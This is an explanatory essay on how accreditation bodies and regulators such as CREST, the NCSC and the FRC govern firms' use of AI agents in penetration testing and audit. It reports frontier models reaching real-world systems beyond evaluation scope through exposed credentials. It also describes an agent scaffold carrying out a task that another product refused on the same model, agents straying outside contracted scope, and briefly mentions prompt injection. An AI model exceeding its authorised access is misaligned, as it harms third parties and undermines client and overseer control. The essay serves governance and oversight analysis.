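# Professional accreditation bodies and the governance of AI agents used by service firms

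## How professional bodies govern firms, and where AI agents come in

A professional body sets standards for an occupation or a type of firm and can admit, discipline or exclude members. Lawyers, accountants and surveyors have had such bodies since the nineteenth century. Firms that test computer systems for security flaws have a much younger one, CREST. All of these bodies developed around work done by people, and their rules mostly cover what a person must know to practise, who may lead a job and who is responsible if it goes wrong.

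Member firms now hand some of that work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent can explain why a password is weak, as a chatbot can, but it can also try the password, log in, look around and pick the next machine to attack. Lin, Jones and colleagues built one such system, ARTEMIS, to test network security, and describe it in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). One AI model supervises a changing group of sub-agents that probe the network, and a separate component checks whether their findings are real.

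Several professional bodies have begun to write rules for how service firms use AI agents. It is unclear whether such rules can govern an agent once its developer has released it.

### One job, from developer to client

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. Testers use "the tools and techniques that an adversary might employ", according to the UK government's skill definition, *Penetration testing*. Those tools can do damage. Lin and colleagues point out that even the routine first step, a large scan to list the machines on a network, can degrade a service much as a hostile flood of traffic would.

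Suppose a manufacturer hires a security firm for such a test, and the firm uses an agent.

The developer of the underlying model acts first, by deciding who gets access. OpenAI's Daybreak programme sorts security users into tiers, and a firm that wants to use OpenAI's models for penetration testing needs the Daybreak Red tier. OpenAI reviews each applicant's identity, intended use and risk before granting approval. The models then refuse less often on requests for which the firm has switched Daybreak on. Ordinary Daybreak access is for internal use, but *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme for firms that want to use the models in work for customers. These controls apply mainly when a firm seeks access. After that, OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within the approved scope, and it is not a party to the contract that sets which of the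 manufacturer's servers the firm may touch.

Next the security firm builds or rents an agent that runs on the model. The agent's scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, can change both how well the model performs and what it refuses to do. Lin and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in five scaffolds. With ARTEMIS, it outscored half of the study's ten human professionals; with OpenAI's own Codex, two; and with CyAgent, a research scaffold, none. With MAPTA and Incalmo, it found nothing. Anthropic's Claude Code refused the task, while a version of ARTEMIS using the same Claude model went ahead. These models are more than a year old, but a safeguard that works in one product can probably still fail in an agent that another firm builds on the same model.

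The firm makes the choices that the developer and the client do not. It decides which parts of the test to give the agent and which to leave to a person. It also sets the agent's permissions, which cover the accounts, tools and addresses it can use and the point at which it has to stop and ask. Loose permissions can let an agent reach systems outside the test. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, and that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A client's network may well contain exposed credentials too, and some could open the systems of a supplier who never agreed to any test.

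The firm also decides how much client data the agent receives. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, runs a penetration-testing scheme called CHECK. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) tells customers to give the testing firm their security architecture documents, such as a map of the network, and any current report on the network's vulnerabilities. If the agent runs on a model developer's servers, any of this material that the firm gives the agent leaves the firm.

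Someone at the firm then has to review the agent's findings and remove false alarms. The better of two ARTEMIS versions submitted eleven findings, of which nine were valid. The other also submitted eleven, but only 55% were valid. Eight of the ten humans submitted nothing invalid. Gaps in an agent's search are harder to spot than false alarms. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the humans kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time. A report with no serious findings looks the same to the client whether a person searched for ten hours or an agent stopped after 20 minutes, unless the firm states the difference.

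The client agrees the scope and hours of a test, and in some tests it does much more. Banks, for instance, undergo threat-led penetration tests, which imitate a particular real attacker and which financial regulators often require. In the version that CREST describes, the bank stays in control throughout, can order a temporary halt, and names a senior executive who answers for the exercise. But even a client that can stop a test relies mostly on the firm's own report to learn what an agent did during it.

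### Accreditation, certification and licence

If the client cannot check the firm's choices, it may look for somebody who has checked them. Three kinds of approval are available, and people often confuse their names.

Accreditation, as CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) defines it, is a body's formal finding that a firm meets its standard for a service. A firm that CREST has accredited for penetration testing, for example, has passed an audit of its quality processes, data handling and technical methods, and has shown that it employs competent consultants. Certification is an assessor's confirmation that a person, product or management system meets a standard. One example is Cyber Essentials Plus, which the NCSC requires of every company in CHECK. The international standards field uses "accreditation" differently. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, reserves the word for organisations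 that themselves test, calibrate, inspect or certify (*Accreditation vs certification*, 2020).

A licence is legal permission that a person or firm must have to do the work. Door supervisors, who guard the doors of venues such as nightclubs, need one from the Security Industry Authority. The Department for Business and Trade's *UK regulated professions and their regulators* lists occupations for which the law requires a qualification or some equivalent. It includes door supervisors, farriers, train drivers and solicitors, but not penetration testers or surveyors. Penetration testers therefore do not need the state's permission to attack a client's network with the client's consent.

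### Entry, inspection and exclusion

A professional body has three powers over a firm. It can set conditions for entry, inspect the firm's work, and throw the firm out.

CREST decides which companies to admit mostly by reviewing documents. Applicants submit the policies, processes and procedures behind their service, CREST's staff assess them, and members then go through what CREST's *Our Mission* calls a "lighter touch" renewal each year. More than 500 companies have passed. The NCSC has further requirements for companies joining CHECK, including security clearance for every tester and a check for convictions such as fraud.

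CHECK is also the clearer example of inspection. The NCSC samples members' work at random through the year, which it can do because members must submit their reports on all systems below the SECRET classification. For more sensitive systems, the customer keeps the report and provides it on request. Under CREST's code, members must report their own breaches and tell clients how to complain. CREST can investigate and require a firm to change its procedures.

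CREST can suspend or remove a member, take it off the website, bar it from reapplying and tell third parties what happened.

A professional body's powers to set entry conditions, inspect firms and expel them all depend on how much firms value membership. Firms accept the conditions and inspections only if they would lose something by staying out, and expulsion is only as serious a penalty as membership was valuable. That value comes from one of three sources.

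A legal monopoly gives a professional body its strongest hold over members. According to the government's entry for the profession, *Solicitor*, solicitors may carry out five of the six "reserved legal activities", which are kinds of legal work that only authorised people may do. A solicitor who loses the right to practise can no longer do this work.

A buyer's requirement can give accredited firms a near-monopoly in one market. The Bank of England's CBEST programme consists of threat-led tests on the live systems of financial firms. Regulators require these tests of institutions they consider systemically important, as American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* explains, and CREST-accredited providers carry them out, according to Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*. A testing firm without accreditation cannot do this work, though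 no law stops it from testing anyone else. CHECK has a similar effect in central government, the public sector and critical infrastructure, for which the NCSC developed it.

Where neither the law nor the buyer requires accreditation, it affects a firm only through reputation. If the manufacturer in the example has never heard of CREST, a firm that CREST expelled last month can still win the contract.

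CREST's oversight has two further limits, and both matter when agents do the testing. First, its additional rules for accredited members apply only to jobs sold as CREST assignments. A member can run the same test with the same staff outside those rules if the tender or contract says so. Second, CREST prescribes how members should work but "does not underwrite the result". The code still covers most of the firm's choices along the chain: members must document the scope, protect client information, resist pressure to use inappropriate tools, and put a suitably qualified consultant in charge of each task. It defines a consultant as a skilled person, so an agent counts as one of the firm's tools. CREST has since written separate rules for AI.

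### From voluntary bodies to statutory ones

CREST membership is voluntary, and the industry writes and enforces its own rules, an arrangement known as self-regulation.

The UK government's guidance, *Check which professions are regulated in the UK*, distinguishes professions that legally require qualifications or experience from those in which a chartered body grants a status. Surveying is in the second group. Much surveying work is open to anyone, but only members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) can use the title "chartered surveyor". A surveyor expelled from RICS therefore loses the title and any work that clients or lenders reserve for people who hold it.

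The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors in England and Wales under powers the Law Society has delegated to it. It has authority over law firms as well as individual lawyers. Firms carry the primary responsibility for compliance, and individuals answer for their own conduct, as the SRA's *Where we fit with other approved regulators* sets out. An AI agent is neither a firm nor an individual, so when one makes a mistake in a client's case, the firm, a named lawyer, or both must take responsibility.

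The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which has issued guidance on AI in audit, is at the statutory end. It oversees five recognised accountancy bodies, including the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. These bodies supervise the auditors who carry out statutory audits, which are the audits of company accounts required by law. This is co-regulation, in which the state requires, supervises or can enforce a profession's rules. The SRA's regime is also a form of co-regulation.

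A body's place on this line reflects the history of its profession and has little to do with how much harm an agent could cause in that field. Security testing has the weakest legal backing of the four, yet agents have advanced most strikingly there.

### What agents can now do in security work

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into from a first foothold. In April 2026 a model completed one of the institute's ranges, a small and weakly defended company network, for the first time. The institute then spent five months on a much harder range named Zero Energy. It built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and nobody deliberately added a way in. The NCSC reviewed the design.

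The first time the AI Security Institute used the Zero Energy cyber range, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Lin and colleagues put a professional penetration tester at $60 an hour, so the median run cost less than three hours of a tester's time.

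The test was easier than a real break-in in some respects. No security team was watching the network, the institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly stresses. The first two caveats matter less for a testing firm than for a criminal. In an ordinary penetration test, the client has agreed to the attack and often lets it run. GPT-6.2 Astra also refuses fewer requests from a firm with Daybreak Red approval, so the firm works in conditions closer to the test's than a member of the public would, though some safeguards stay on. The institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

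Agents were less successful in a different test, on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol, and neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite". Agents can thus do much of the technical work in a penetration test, though not all of it. Neither result shows whether an agent would keep to the scope of a contract or produce a report that a client could rely on, which are the parts of the job that a professional body's rules address.

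There are three main positions on whether such rules can govern how firms use AI agents. One is that voluntary accreditation works, because buyers favour accredited firms and a specialist body can write precise rules quickly. Another is that only duties binding every member work, because the firms that most need a rule are the most likely to opt out. Sceptics of both hold that accreditation mostly leads firms to acquire policies and a certificate without changing how they use their agents.

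## The case for voluntary accreditation: CREST and security testers

Supporters of voluntary accreditation first point to testers' expertise. An experienced penetration tester knows which scans can crash an old factory controller and which of an agent's findings to distrust, knowledge that an official drafting a statute usually has to ask for. Testers can also revise a standard without waiting for parliamentary time. They have a commercial reason to want a good standard, because their business depends on clients trusting outsiders to attack their systems. Jed Kafetz, head of commercial innovation at Claranet, says, "Trust is the thing we sell" (Claranet, 2026). Claranet sells security testing and has signed CREST's AI Charter, and Kafetz sits on CREST's UK Council.

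Practitioners run much of CREST. Representatives of the member companies elect its Council, and CREST engages people from those companies to deliver its certifications, according to its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026). Poireault reports in *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms* (2026) that CREST describes its model as self-regulation and hopes the Charter will make "regulation less necessary and the compliance burden lighter". CREST wants governments to play a supporting role. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, told Poireault that CREST would welcome regulators pointing firms to its principles, and that countries should align their national standards with CREST's.

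### Why a firm would accept rules it could avoid

Suppose two firms bid to test the manufacturer's network. One has a tester watch its agent and rechecks every finding, while the other runs its agent overnight and forwards whatever it produces. The two reports may look much the same, so the manufacturer picks the cheaper bid, and the careful firm loses the work or becomes less careful. Accreditation can fix this if an outsider checks the careful firm and the careless one cannot easily get the same accreditation.

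Voluntary accreditation also depends on clients caring about the badge. Jones (2026), in *CREST Research*, reports that 85% of the 62 security providers CREST surveyed in 19 countries expected clients to ask about AI use in testing. This forecast by sellers helps to explain why firms would join a scheme, but it doesn't show that clients will pay more for an accredited firm or reject an unaccredited one. The same research also found a possible deterrent. Using AI in a controlled way requires developers, validation testing and strong review, which can raise a firm's costs in the short term, and the careless firm in the example avoids most of those costs.

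In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of such arrangements. They argue that a regulator should begin with persuasion and move to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence only when a firm won't cooperate. They draw this as a pyramid, with most cases staying at the base. They apply the same idea to whole industries. The state first lets an industry regulate itself, and takes over more of the job if firms abuse that freedom. Firms cooperate at the early stages partly because they know tougher measures can follow.

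CREST belongs at the base of that pyramid, but there is little at the top. Penetration testers need no licence, so no agency can revoke one. A few large buyers have something close to that power through schemes such as CHECK. Otherwise, there is only the prospect of a future law. Compare the Cloud's *CREST AI Charter signs up 60 cybersecurity firms across 17 countries* presents that prospect as a motive, describing vendors as keen to settle the governance question "before regulators do it for them".

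Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees argue in *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997) that self-regulation is not always a sham. In their account, it works best where firms' interests overlap with the public's, where firms share norms and press each other to keep them, and where outsiders can see the results and have some power to step in. Security testing meets these conditions unevenly. A firm whose agent leaks a client's network map will probably lose that client, so the firm shares the public's interest in confidentiality. Their interests overlap much less on harms the client never notices, such as a shallow test or an agent that strays into a supplier's system.

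### From a roundtable to a standard

In February 2026, CREST brought together senior people from its member companies in Abu Dhabi to discuss how they used AI. By Jones's account, they used it for early steps such as listing the machines on a network, for checking configurations and for writing reports, and some had cut the preparation and reporting phases from weeks to days. They were warier of using it for the break-in itself. One participant said, "The AI guard rail is me." The group's list of hazards, which is a good argument for asking practitioners, included tools that are little more than a wrapper around another company's model, tools that direct a series of actions without clear controls, weak audit trails, and unclear liability.

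The roundtable proposed nine principles for using AI in security services, and CREST published a set of them in March. The Charter, which lets organisations declare support for the principles, followed on 12 June, with a press launch on 9 July. On 28 July CREST opened applications for accreditation in AI-enabled penetration testing, and on 25 August it launched a separate standard for firms that test AI systems.

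CREST therefore took about five months to go from a discussion to a standard that firms could apply for. "In such a fast-moving space, there was no time to waste," Benson said in Sims's *CREST introduces inaugural AI additions to cyber security standards*. CREST launched the accreditation before any firm had earned it because, Benson said in Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, waiting a few more months for members to qualify would have made the launch less meaningful. The first ten firms qualified in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

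CREST wrote its rules quickly, but they may suit last year's tools better than current ones. Most firms in its survey used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to draft, summarise and analyse, and fewer had adopted specialist AI testing platforms. CREST wrote the rules for a human tester using an AI assistant. A few months later, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network without human help. CREST has asked its AI Working Group to refine the standards, and the case for self-regulation now depends on how quickly the group does so.

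### The nine principles

CREST words each principle as a pledge by the firm, beginning with "We". Several deal with ordinary good management. The firm promises to decide what it is using AI for and how that might affect the client, maintain its AI tools for as long as it uses them, protect prompts and outputs as well as client files, and have a fallback for when an AI service goes down. It also promises to tell clients whether their data may train a model or leave an agreed jurisdiction. The principles on transparency, records, boundaries and suppliers matter most for agents.

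On transparency, firms pledge to "inform clients of relevant AI use", including use of other companies' tools, where it may affect the service, the client's data, decisions, contractual commitments or risk. They also pledge to explain the benefits and limits. An agent that tries passwords on a client's servers clearly affects the service, so the firm has to disclose it. The firm probably doesn't have to disclose a tool that corrects the grammar of a report. For uses between these two, the firm judges what is relevant. According to Poireault's article, signatories inform clients "whenever AI is used", which goes further than CREST's text.

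The principle on records covers how the firm delivered the service, reached its conclusions and checked the quality. AI use should be "traceable and reviewable", and the firm keeps records to support outside review "where appropriate". For an agent, a useful record would list every command it ran, the results and who approved the risky steps. CREST's wording doesn't go into that detail or say how long to keep records, so a firm with only a two-line note could believe that it complies.

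CREST comes closest to addressing agents in its rules on boundaries. "Suitably competent personnel" must oversee AI-enabled activities, "including autonomous or semi-autonomous activities", and must review the output, challenge decisions and intervene where necessary. The AI has to stay within the firm's own controls and, where relevant, the scope agreed with the client. Firms must use both technical and procedural controls to keep it there. The difference between the two is important for an agent, because it may not follow an instruction to use only the permitted servers, while a firewall that blocks every other address works regardless.

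Firms identify the outside AI products and providers that matter to a service, assess their risks, and tell clients about dependencies that could affect them. A firm that rents an agent may depend on the agent's vendor, the model's developer and whoever runs the servers. Lin and colleagues found that the same model can refuse a task in one agent and carry it out in another, so the firm has to check the whole agent rather than just the model, and check it again when a supplier changes a part.

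The principles use words such as "relevant", "material" and "proportionate" throughout. This wording lets the same text suit a five-person consultancy and a multinational, and it avoids tying CREST to today's products. It also lets each firm decide how much it must do to meet each principle, unless someone outside the firm checks.

### What a firm promises when it signs the Charter

Signing the Charter brings no such check. Signatories "agree to publicly support" the principles, which CREST says they do by recognising them as "a practical foundation for responsible AI use in cybersecurity" and by helping to shape trusted services. A firm could do both in good faith and still keep no log of what its agents do.

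Organisations outside CREST's membership can join as community signatories. CREST requires them to confirm their commitment to the principles, nominate someone to sign, agree to appear on a public list, and show a legitimate interest in the field. Universities, government agencies and makers of AI tools are eligible. Community signatories don't have to submit evidence about how they use AI, and many don't sell security testing.

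Some signatories treat the Charter as more than this. CovertSwarm, a founding signatory, describes it as setting out "the standards organizations should be meeting" when they use AI in security services, and as a source of questions for buyers. The second use may be more valuable. A buyer can use the nine principles to ask a firm for its logs, its supplier list and the name of the person who can stop the agent. If the firm writes its answers into the contract, the buyer can enforce them, whatever the Charter's wording.

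CREST's announcement, *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter* (Simpson, 2026), presents the Charter as a public commitment to responsible use and a first step, with further work on assurance to follow. Benson told Poireault that it was "absolutely critical" to move quickly from principles to standards that assessors could use.

### Domain 7, for the whole firm

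The July standards are meant to do that. CREST's launch announcement (Simpson, 2026) describes their two parts. Domain 7, "Responsible AI Use", is part of the Company General Requirements, which CREST sets for all accredited providers, whatever service they sell. Annex B, "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing", is part of the penetration-testing standard and covers the use of AI during a test.

CREST emails the standards to anyone who fills in a form. Denis Kucinic, vice-president of operations at the testing firm Packetlabs, summarises the requirements in *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?* Kucinic is an interested party, since Packetlabs was one of the first ten firms to gain the accreditation and advertises the fact, but the summary is specific.

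Domain 7 applies when AI use is "material". According to Kucinic, CREST defines this broadly to include any use that involves client information, credentials, logs, screenshots, source code or evidence of a vulnerability, even if the AI only summarises them. For example, a tester who pastes a client's server log into a personal chatbot account for a summary has made material use of AI. Firms must have policies on approved AI tools, restrict other tools, set up oversight, and make sure that staff understand the tools' strengths and weaknesses. A firm could lose its accreditation if staff use tools it hasn't approved, a practice often called shadow AI.

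Domain 7's wording clearly improves on the Charter's, whose principles leave a firm to work out which uses are relevant. Domain 7 names the kinds of material that bring a use within the rules, and an agent on a client's network handles nearly all of them within its first hour.

### Using AI to test, and testing AI

The August standard, Security Testing of AI, has a similar name but is for firms whose clients want their own AI systems tested. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) explains that it covers systems built on generative AI and large language models, as used in applications, products and business processes, and that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods and governance. *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the standard also covers clients' AI agents and that the first four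 firms qualified in November.

Such systems have weaknesses that an ordinary penetration tester may never have seen. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI will read. Other attacks tamper with the documents that an AI system retrieves or target the software that coordinates its parts.

A firm that probes a bank's customer chatbot by hand needs the skills in Security Testing of AI, but Annex B doesn't apply. If the firm sends an agent into a warehouse's ordinary office network, Annex B applies and the August standard doesn't. If it uses an agent to attack the chatbot, both apply. Buyers can easily mistake one credential for the other, and a firm that is very good at breaking other people's AI systems may still be careless with its own. The two bodies of knowledge overlap on prompt injection,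 because an agent exploring a client's network reads files that strangers may have written and is therefore vulnerable to it too.

### One engagement under the rules

Annex B has six areas, numbered PT-AI.1 to PT-AI.6 in Kucinic's summary. Suppose the manufacturer hires an accredited firm to test its office network and the server that schedules its production line. The firm wants an agent to do much of the searching.

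Before anyone signs a contract, the firm tells the manufacturer that it plans to use an agent, what the agent will do, whose model it runs on and where the data will go. Packetlabs puts such commitments in its statement of work, so they bind it under contract as well as under CREST's rules. A Packetlabs client can ask for a test without AI, but Packetlabs then rescopes the job and quotes again, so the price may change.

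Under PT-AI.1, the firm also has to state where AI fits into its method and keep qualified people responsible for the outcome. In this test, the agent will map the network, look for weak passwords and suggest ways to break in. A named tester will decide which of those ways to try.

PT-AI.2 limits the agent's scope to what the client approved. The firm loads the manufacturer's addresses into a filter and blocks all others. On the second day, the agent finds a password in a shared folder that would open a parts supplier's ordering portal. The tester should report the exposed password and leave the portal alone. The manufacturer couldn't authorise a login there because the portal belongs to the supplier.

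PT-AI.3 covers how a firm protects the client data that passes through its AI tools, including where it stores and processes that data. Examples include a network map or a password found in a shared folder. Packetlabs keeps AI processing within the client's region. If no suitable service is available there, it does that activity without AI rather than use a service in another country. It also has manual procedures ready in case an AI service fails partway through a test.

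Next, the agent writes code to exploit a flaw in the scheduling server. A mistake in that code could stop the production line. PT-AI.4 requires the firm to keep unsafe or uncontrolled attack material away from live systems, so the tester reads the code, tries it on a copy of the server, and then runs it at a time the manufacturer has agreed to.

This kind of oversight removes some of the appeal of agents, because an agent that has to wait for a person before each exploit will take longer and cost more than one left to run alone. The firm will therefore feel some pressure to approve exploits in batches. Kucinic describes the required supervision as direct, but a tester could use that word for reading every command or for glancing at a dashboard twice a day.

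Kucinic also writes that the annex "explicitly excludes fully autonomous offensive AI activity". That could mean that an accredited firm breaks the rules if it lets an agent attack a client's network unsupervised. It could also mean that such work falls outside the accreditation, so the firm could sell autonomous tests alongside its accredited ones. The second reading would leave the riskiest use of agents without a specific rule. A buyer would benefit from asking the firm which reading it follows and putting the answer in the contract.

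When the search ends, the agent has eleven findings. PT-AI.5 does not allow AI to decide what counts as a finding, so qualified testers confirm that each flaw is real, judge whether an attacker could exploit it, and rate how serious it is. If this agent is as accurate as the weaker version of ARTEMIS, the testers will reject five of the eleven. PT-AI.6 allows the firm to use AI to draft the report and the repair advice, provided an expert reviews everything before the manufacturer sees it. The consultant in charge approves the report and is responsible for it.

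The rules are strongest on what the agent finds. In Kucinic's summary, none of the six areas deals directly with what the agent failed to examine. A tester can carefully confirm real flaws and still sign the report when the agent stopped before reaching half the network. A firm can guard against this under its general testing method by comparing the agent's log with the agreed list of systems. Requiring firms to report that comparison to the client would fix the problem with little extra work.

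### What an applicant has to show

CREST assesses AI use as part of its normal review of an applicant's documents, and the six areas suggest what a firm would need to produce. A policy on approved tools partly meets Domain 7, but to show that staff follow it, the firm also needs records from a real job, with the client's details removed. These would include the authorised scope, the agent's log, the reviewer's notes on each finding and the final report. The notes are most useful when compared with the report. If the agent proposed eleven findings and the report contains six, the notes should show what happened to the other five. If a firm's reports include every finding an agent has ever proposed, an assessor has reason to doubt that anyone reviewed them. An applicant that chooses its own example will pick a good one, so the records are better evidence that a firm can follow the rules than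 that it usually does.

The reviewer's competence matters as much as the notes. Under *Our Accreditation Standards*, CREST assesses the skills, experience and any qualifications of a firm's staff, and whether the team has enough capable people, but it does not require them to hold CREST's own qualifications. This flexibility suits AI work because someone may know a great deal about supervising agents before any exam in the subject exists. It also means that CREST judges firm by firm whether staff are "suitably competent".

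Unlike the Charter, accreditation brings the AI rules into CREST's complaints and disciplinary process. Suppose the manufacturer later learns that nobody reviewed the agent's findings. If the firm has only signed the Charter, the manufacturer can point out that the firm didn't follow the principles it supports. If the firm is accredited, the manufacturer can complain that it broke a requirement CREST had assessed it on, and CREST can discipline the firm.

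### The objection that firms can opt out

A firm can also decline the accreditation. Infosecurity Magazine describes the AI-enabled testing requirements as an optional module that will not affect standard memberships. Critics can fairly object that only careful firms will take the module, so the rules will not bind the careless firms that need them more.

Benson's nearest answer, given to Infosecurity Magazine, is that "unlike voluntary agreements" the accreditation is part of CREST's existing complaints and disciplinary processes, which lets CREST "enforce compliance across the ecosystem". The link to discipline is real and improves on the Charter, but Benson overstates its reach. CREST can discipline a firm under Annex B only if the firm chose to be assessed on it. A member that runs agents and never applies is still bound by CREST's general code on scope, confidentiality and qualified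 staff, but not by the six specific areas.

CREST's better reply is Domain 7. Simpson's announcement lists it among the requirements for all service providers, and Kucinic calls it baseline, in contrast to the optional annex. If CREST applies it that way, every accredited firm that uses AI with client data must govern that use, even if it opts out of Annex B. However, Infosecurity Magazine describes the new requirements as optional both for firms' internal use of AI and for their client work, and Simpson's announcement invites providers to apply for assessment against both additions without setting a date by which existing members must meet Domain 7. CREST's own documents are better evidence than a news report, and its list of standards includes Responsible AI Use in the general requirements while listing the annex separately. Domain 7 is therefore probably compulsory for accredited firms,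 at least from their next assessment.

There is also a case for keeping the annex optional. A firm that does all its testing by hand has no reason to pay for an assessment of agents it doesn't own. An optional badge also helps buyers choose between firms, because not every member has it. This works as long as the firms that use agents most heavily apply. The first cohort offers a little evidence that cautious firms apply first. Packetlabs, one of the ten firms in it, reports that 95% of its penetration testing is manual (Kucinic, *What CREST’s New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity*). That is only one firm, but a company whose whole business is an unsupervised agent would have much more to change and, given the exclusion of fully autonomous attacks, might not qualify at all.

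Buyers could make the annex compulsory in practice without a new law. Kucinic notes that a particular accreditation pathway can require it, and a government department or a bank could write it into a tender. CBEST already works this way for basic accreditation, but CREST has not yet written the AI rules for CBEST's market, threat-led penetration testing. It lists them as "coming soon", along with those for incident response, threat intelligence and security operations. For now, the detailed rules on agents cover ordinary penetration tests, where clients are least likely to insist on them.

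## The case for duties that bind every member: auditors, lawyers and surveyors

A penetration-testing firm can reject CREST's rules on AI-enabled testing and stay in business, but auditors of company accounts must follow auditing standards and solicitors must serve clients competently. Members accept these obligations along with the right to practise, and supporters of binding duties think rules on AI belong among them. Careless firms would then have the same duties as careful ones, even if their clients never ask about AI.

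The argument rests on an old rule that professionals answer for their work, no matter who or what helped them do it. A partner who signs an audit report can't blame the trainee who miscounted the stock. On this view, a professional can't blame an AI agent that misread a contract either, and no regulator has to settle whether the agent is a tool or a colleague. Mark Babington, who is in charge of regulatory standards at the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), applies the rule to AI in the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), saying "it is people - the firms and Responsible Individuals - who are accountable". A Responsible Individual is someone approved to lead and sign statutory audits.

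A partner who could lose the right to sign audits has a reason to control an AI agent regardless of what buyers want. That reason is stronger when regulators punish breaches and when the duty has more legal backing. Auditors' and solicitors' duties have strong legal backing, while surveyors owe theirs as members of a chartered body and certifiers owe theirs as a condition of accreditation. Audit regulators have written the most about agents.

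### Guidance on top of binding standards

Two binding standards matter most for AI in UK audits. ISQM (UK) 1 requires each audit firm to run a quality management system that gives reasonable assurance that its people follow professional standards. ISA (UK) 220 makes the engagement partner, who leads the audit, responsible for its quality. Both standards apply regardless of which tools the firm uses.

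On 30 March 2026 the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, the first guidance of its kind from any audit regulator. Representatives of eight audit firms sat on the working group that developed it, according to the accompanying summary. The FRC wrote it mainly for the central teams that build AI tools and write a firm's audit methods. The FRC was not responding to poor audits, and it presents the guidance as a record of good practice it had seen.

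A firm can ignore the FRC's guidance without breaking a standard. *The risks and rewards of AI*, by the law firm RPC, calls the guidance "non-prescriptive", and throughout the text the FRC leaves the amount of checking to the firm's professional judgement. But if the firm's agent then misses a large error in a company's accounts, the firm still has to show that its quality system gave reasonable assurance. An inspector would probably ask why it skipped checks that its regulator had described in detail. The accountancy body ACCA already treats the guidance as more than advice. Its *AI-related risks in audit* uses the phrase "key regulatory expectations" for both the guidance and a draft statement on the ethical use of AI, which the UK accountancy bodies' joint committee issued for consultation in June.

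### How an AI tool can damage an audit

The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology.

Output is deficient when the tool gets something wrong. A language model may invent or omit information, distort a meaning, reason badly or contradict itself. Agents add further problems because one model, the orchestrator, often plans the work and directs the other components. It may overlook part of the goal, plan the wrong steps, or attribute conclusions to a component that didn't produce them. On a long job, the system may also repeatedly compress its notes to fit the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Each compression can change the goal slightly, until the agent is doing work the auditor didn't ask for.

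People can cause deficient output too. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, but some of it is out of date, so the tool prioritises the wrong things.

Misuse occurs when someone uses a correct output wrongly. Suppose an auditor asks a tool to check whether a set of contracts contains any leases and to summarise the ones it finds. The tool does this well, but the auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for other obligations in them, some of which the company should have recorded in its accounts.

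Methodology is non-compliant when the firm's instructions allow an approach that falls short of auditing standards. An audit can then fail even if the tool works and the auditor follows the instructions perfectly. An agent might, for instance, read all 10,000 of a company's invoices where a person would have tested 60, but it may establish less about each one. The FRC says it may be impossible to compare the two approaches numerically, so the firm has to judge how much evidence the agent's reading provides. A firm that overestimates this will repeat the mistake in every audit that uses the tool.

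### Four groups of safeguards

The FRC's first safeguard against deficient output is system design. Designers can break a large task into smaller ones, have a second model review the first model's work, and constrain both models with fixed rules. These rules can list the tools an agent may use, the actions that need a person's permission and what the agent does after an error. They are useful because, unlike a language model, they work the same way every time.

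The FRC uses "certification" to mean a firm's own process for confirming that a tool works as intended. A firm certifies each tool for a particular use, so approval for summarising minutes doesn't carry over to choosing contracts. Model developers seldom share their training data, and the firm may be unable to inspect other bought-in parts, so it has to rely more on testing the outputs on ordinary work, unusual cases and known weaknesses. The FRC suggests certifying a tool again if an update materially changes its performance, which could happen often for agents built on a supplier's model.

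Staff education and governance cover when and how people may use a tool. A firm can let auditors write their own prompts or restrict them to a library of tested ones. The library is less flexible, but the firm knows that what its staff are using is close to what it tested.

Human review covers an agent's final output, while oversight happens as the agent works. At set control points, a person may check intermediate results, approve an action or choose the next step. The reviewer needs enough expertise to spot errors and has to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because a machine produced it.

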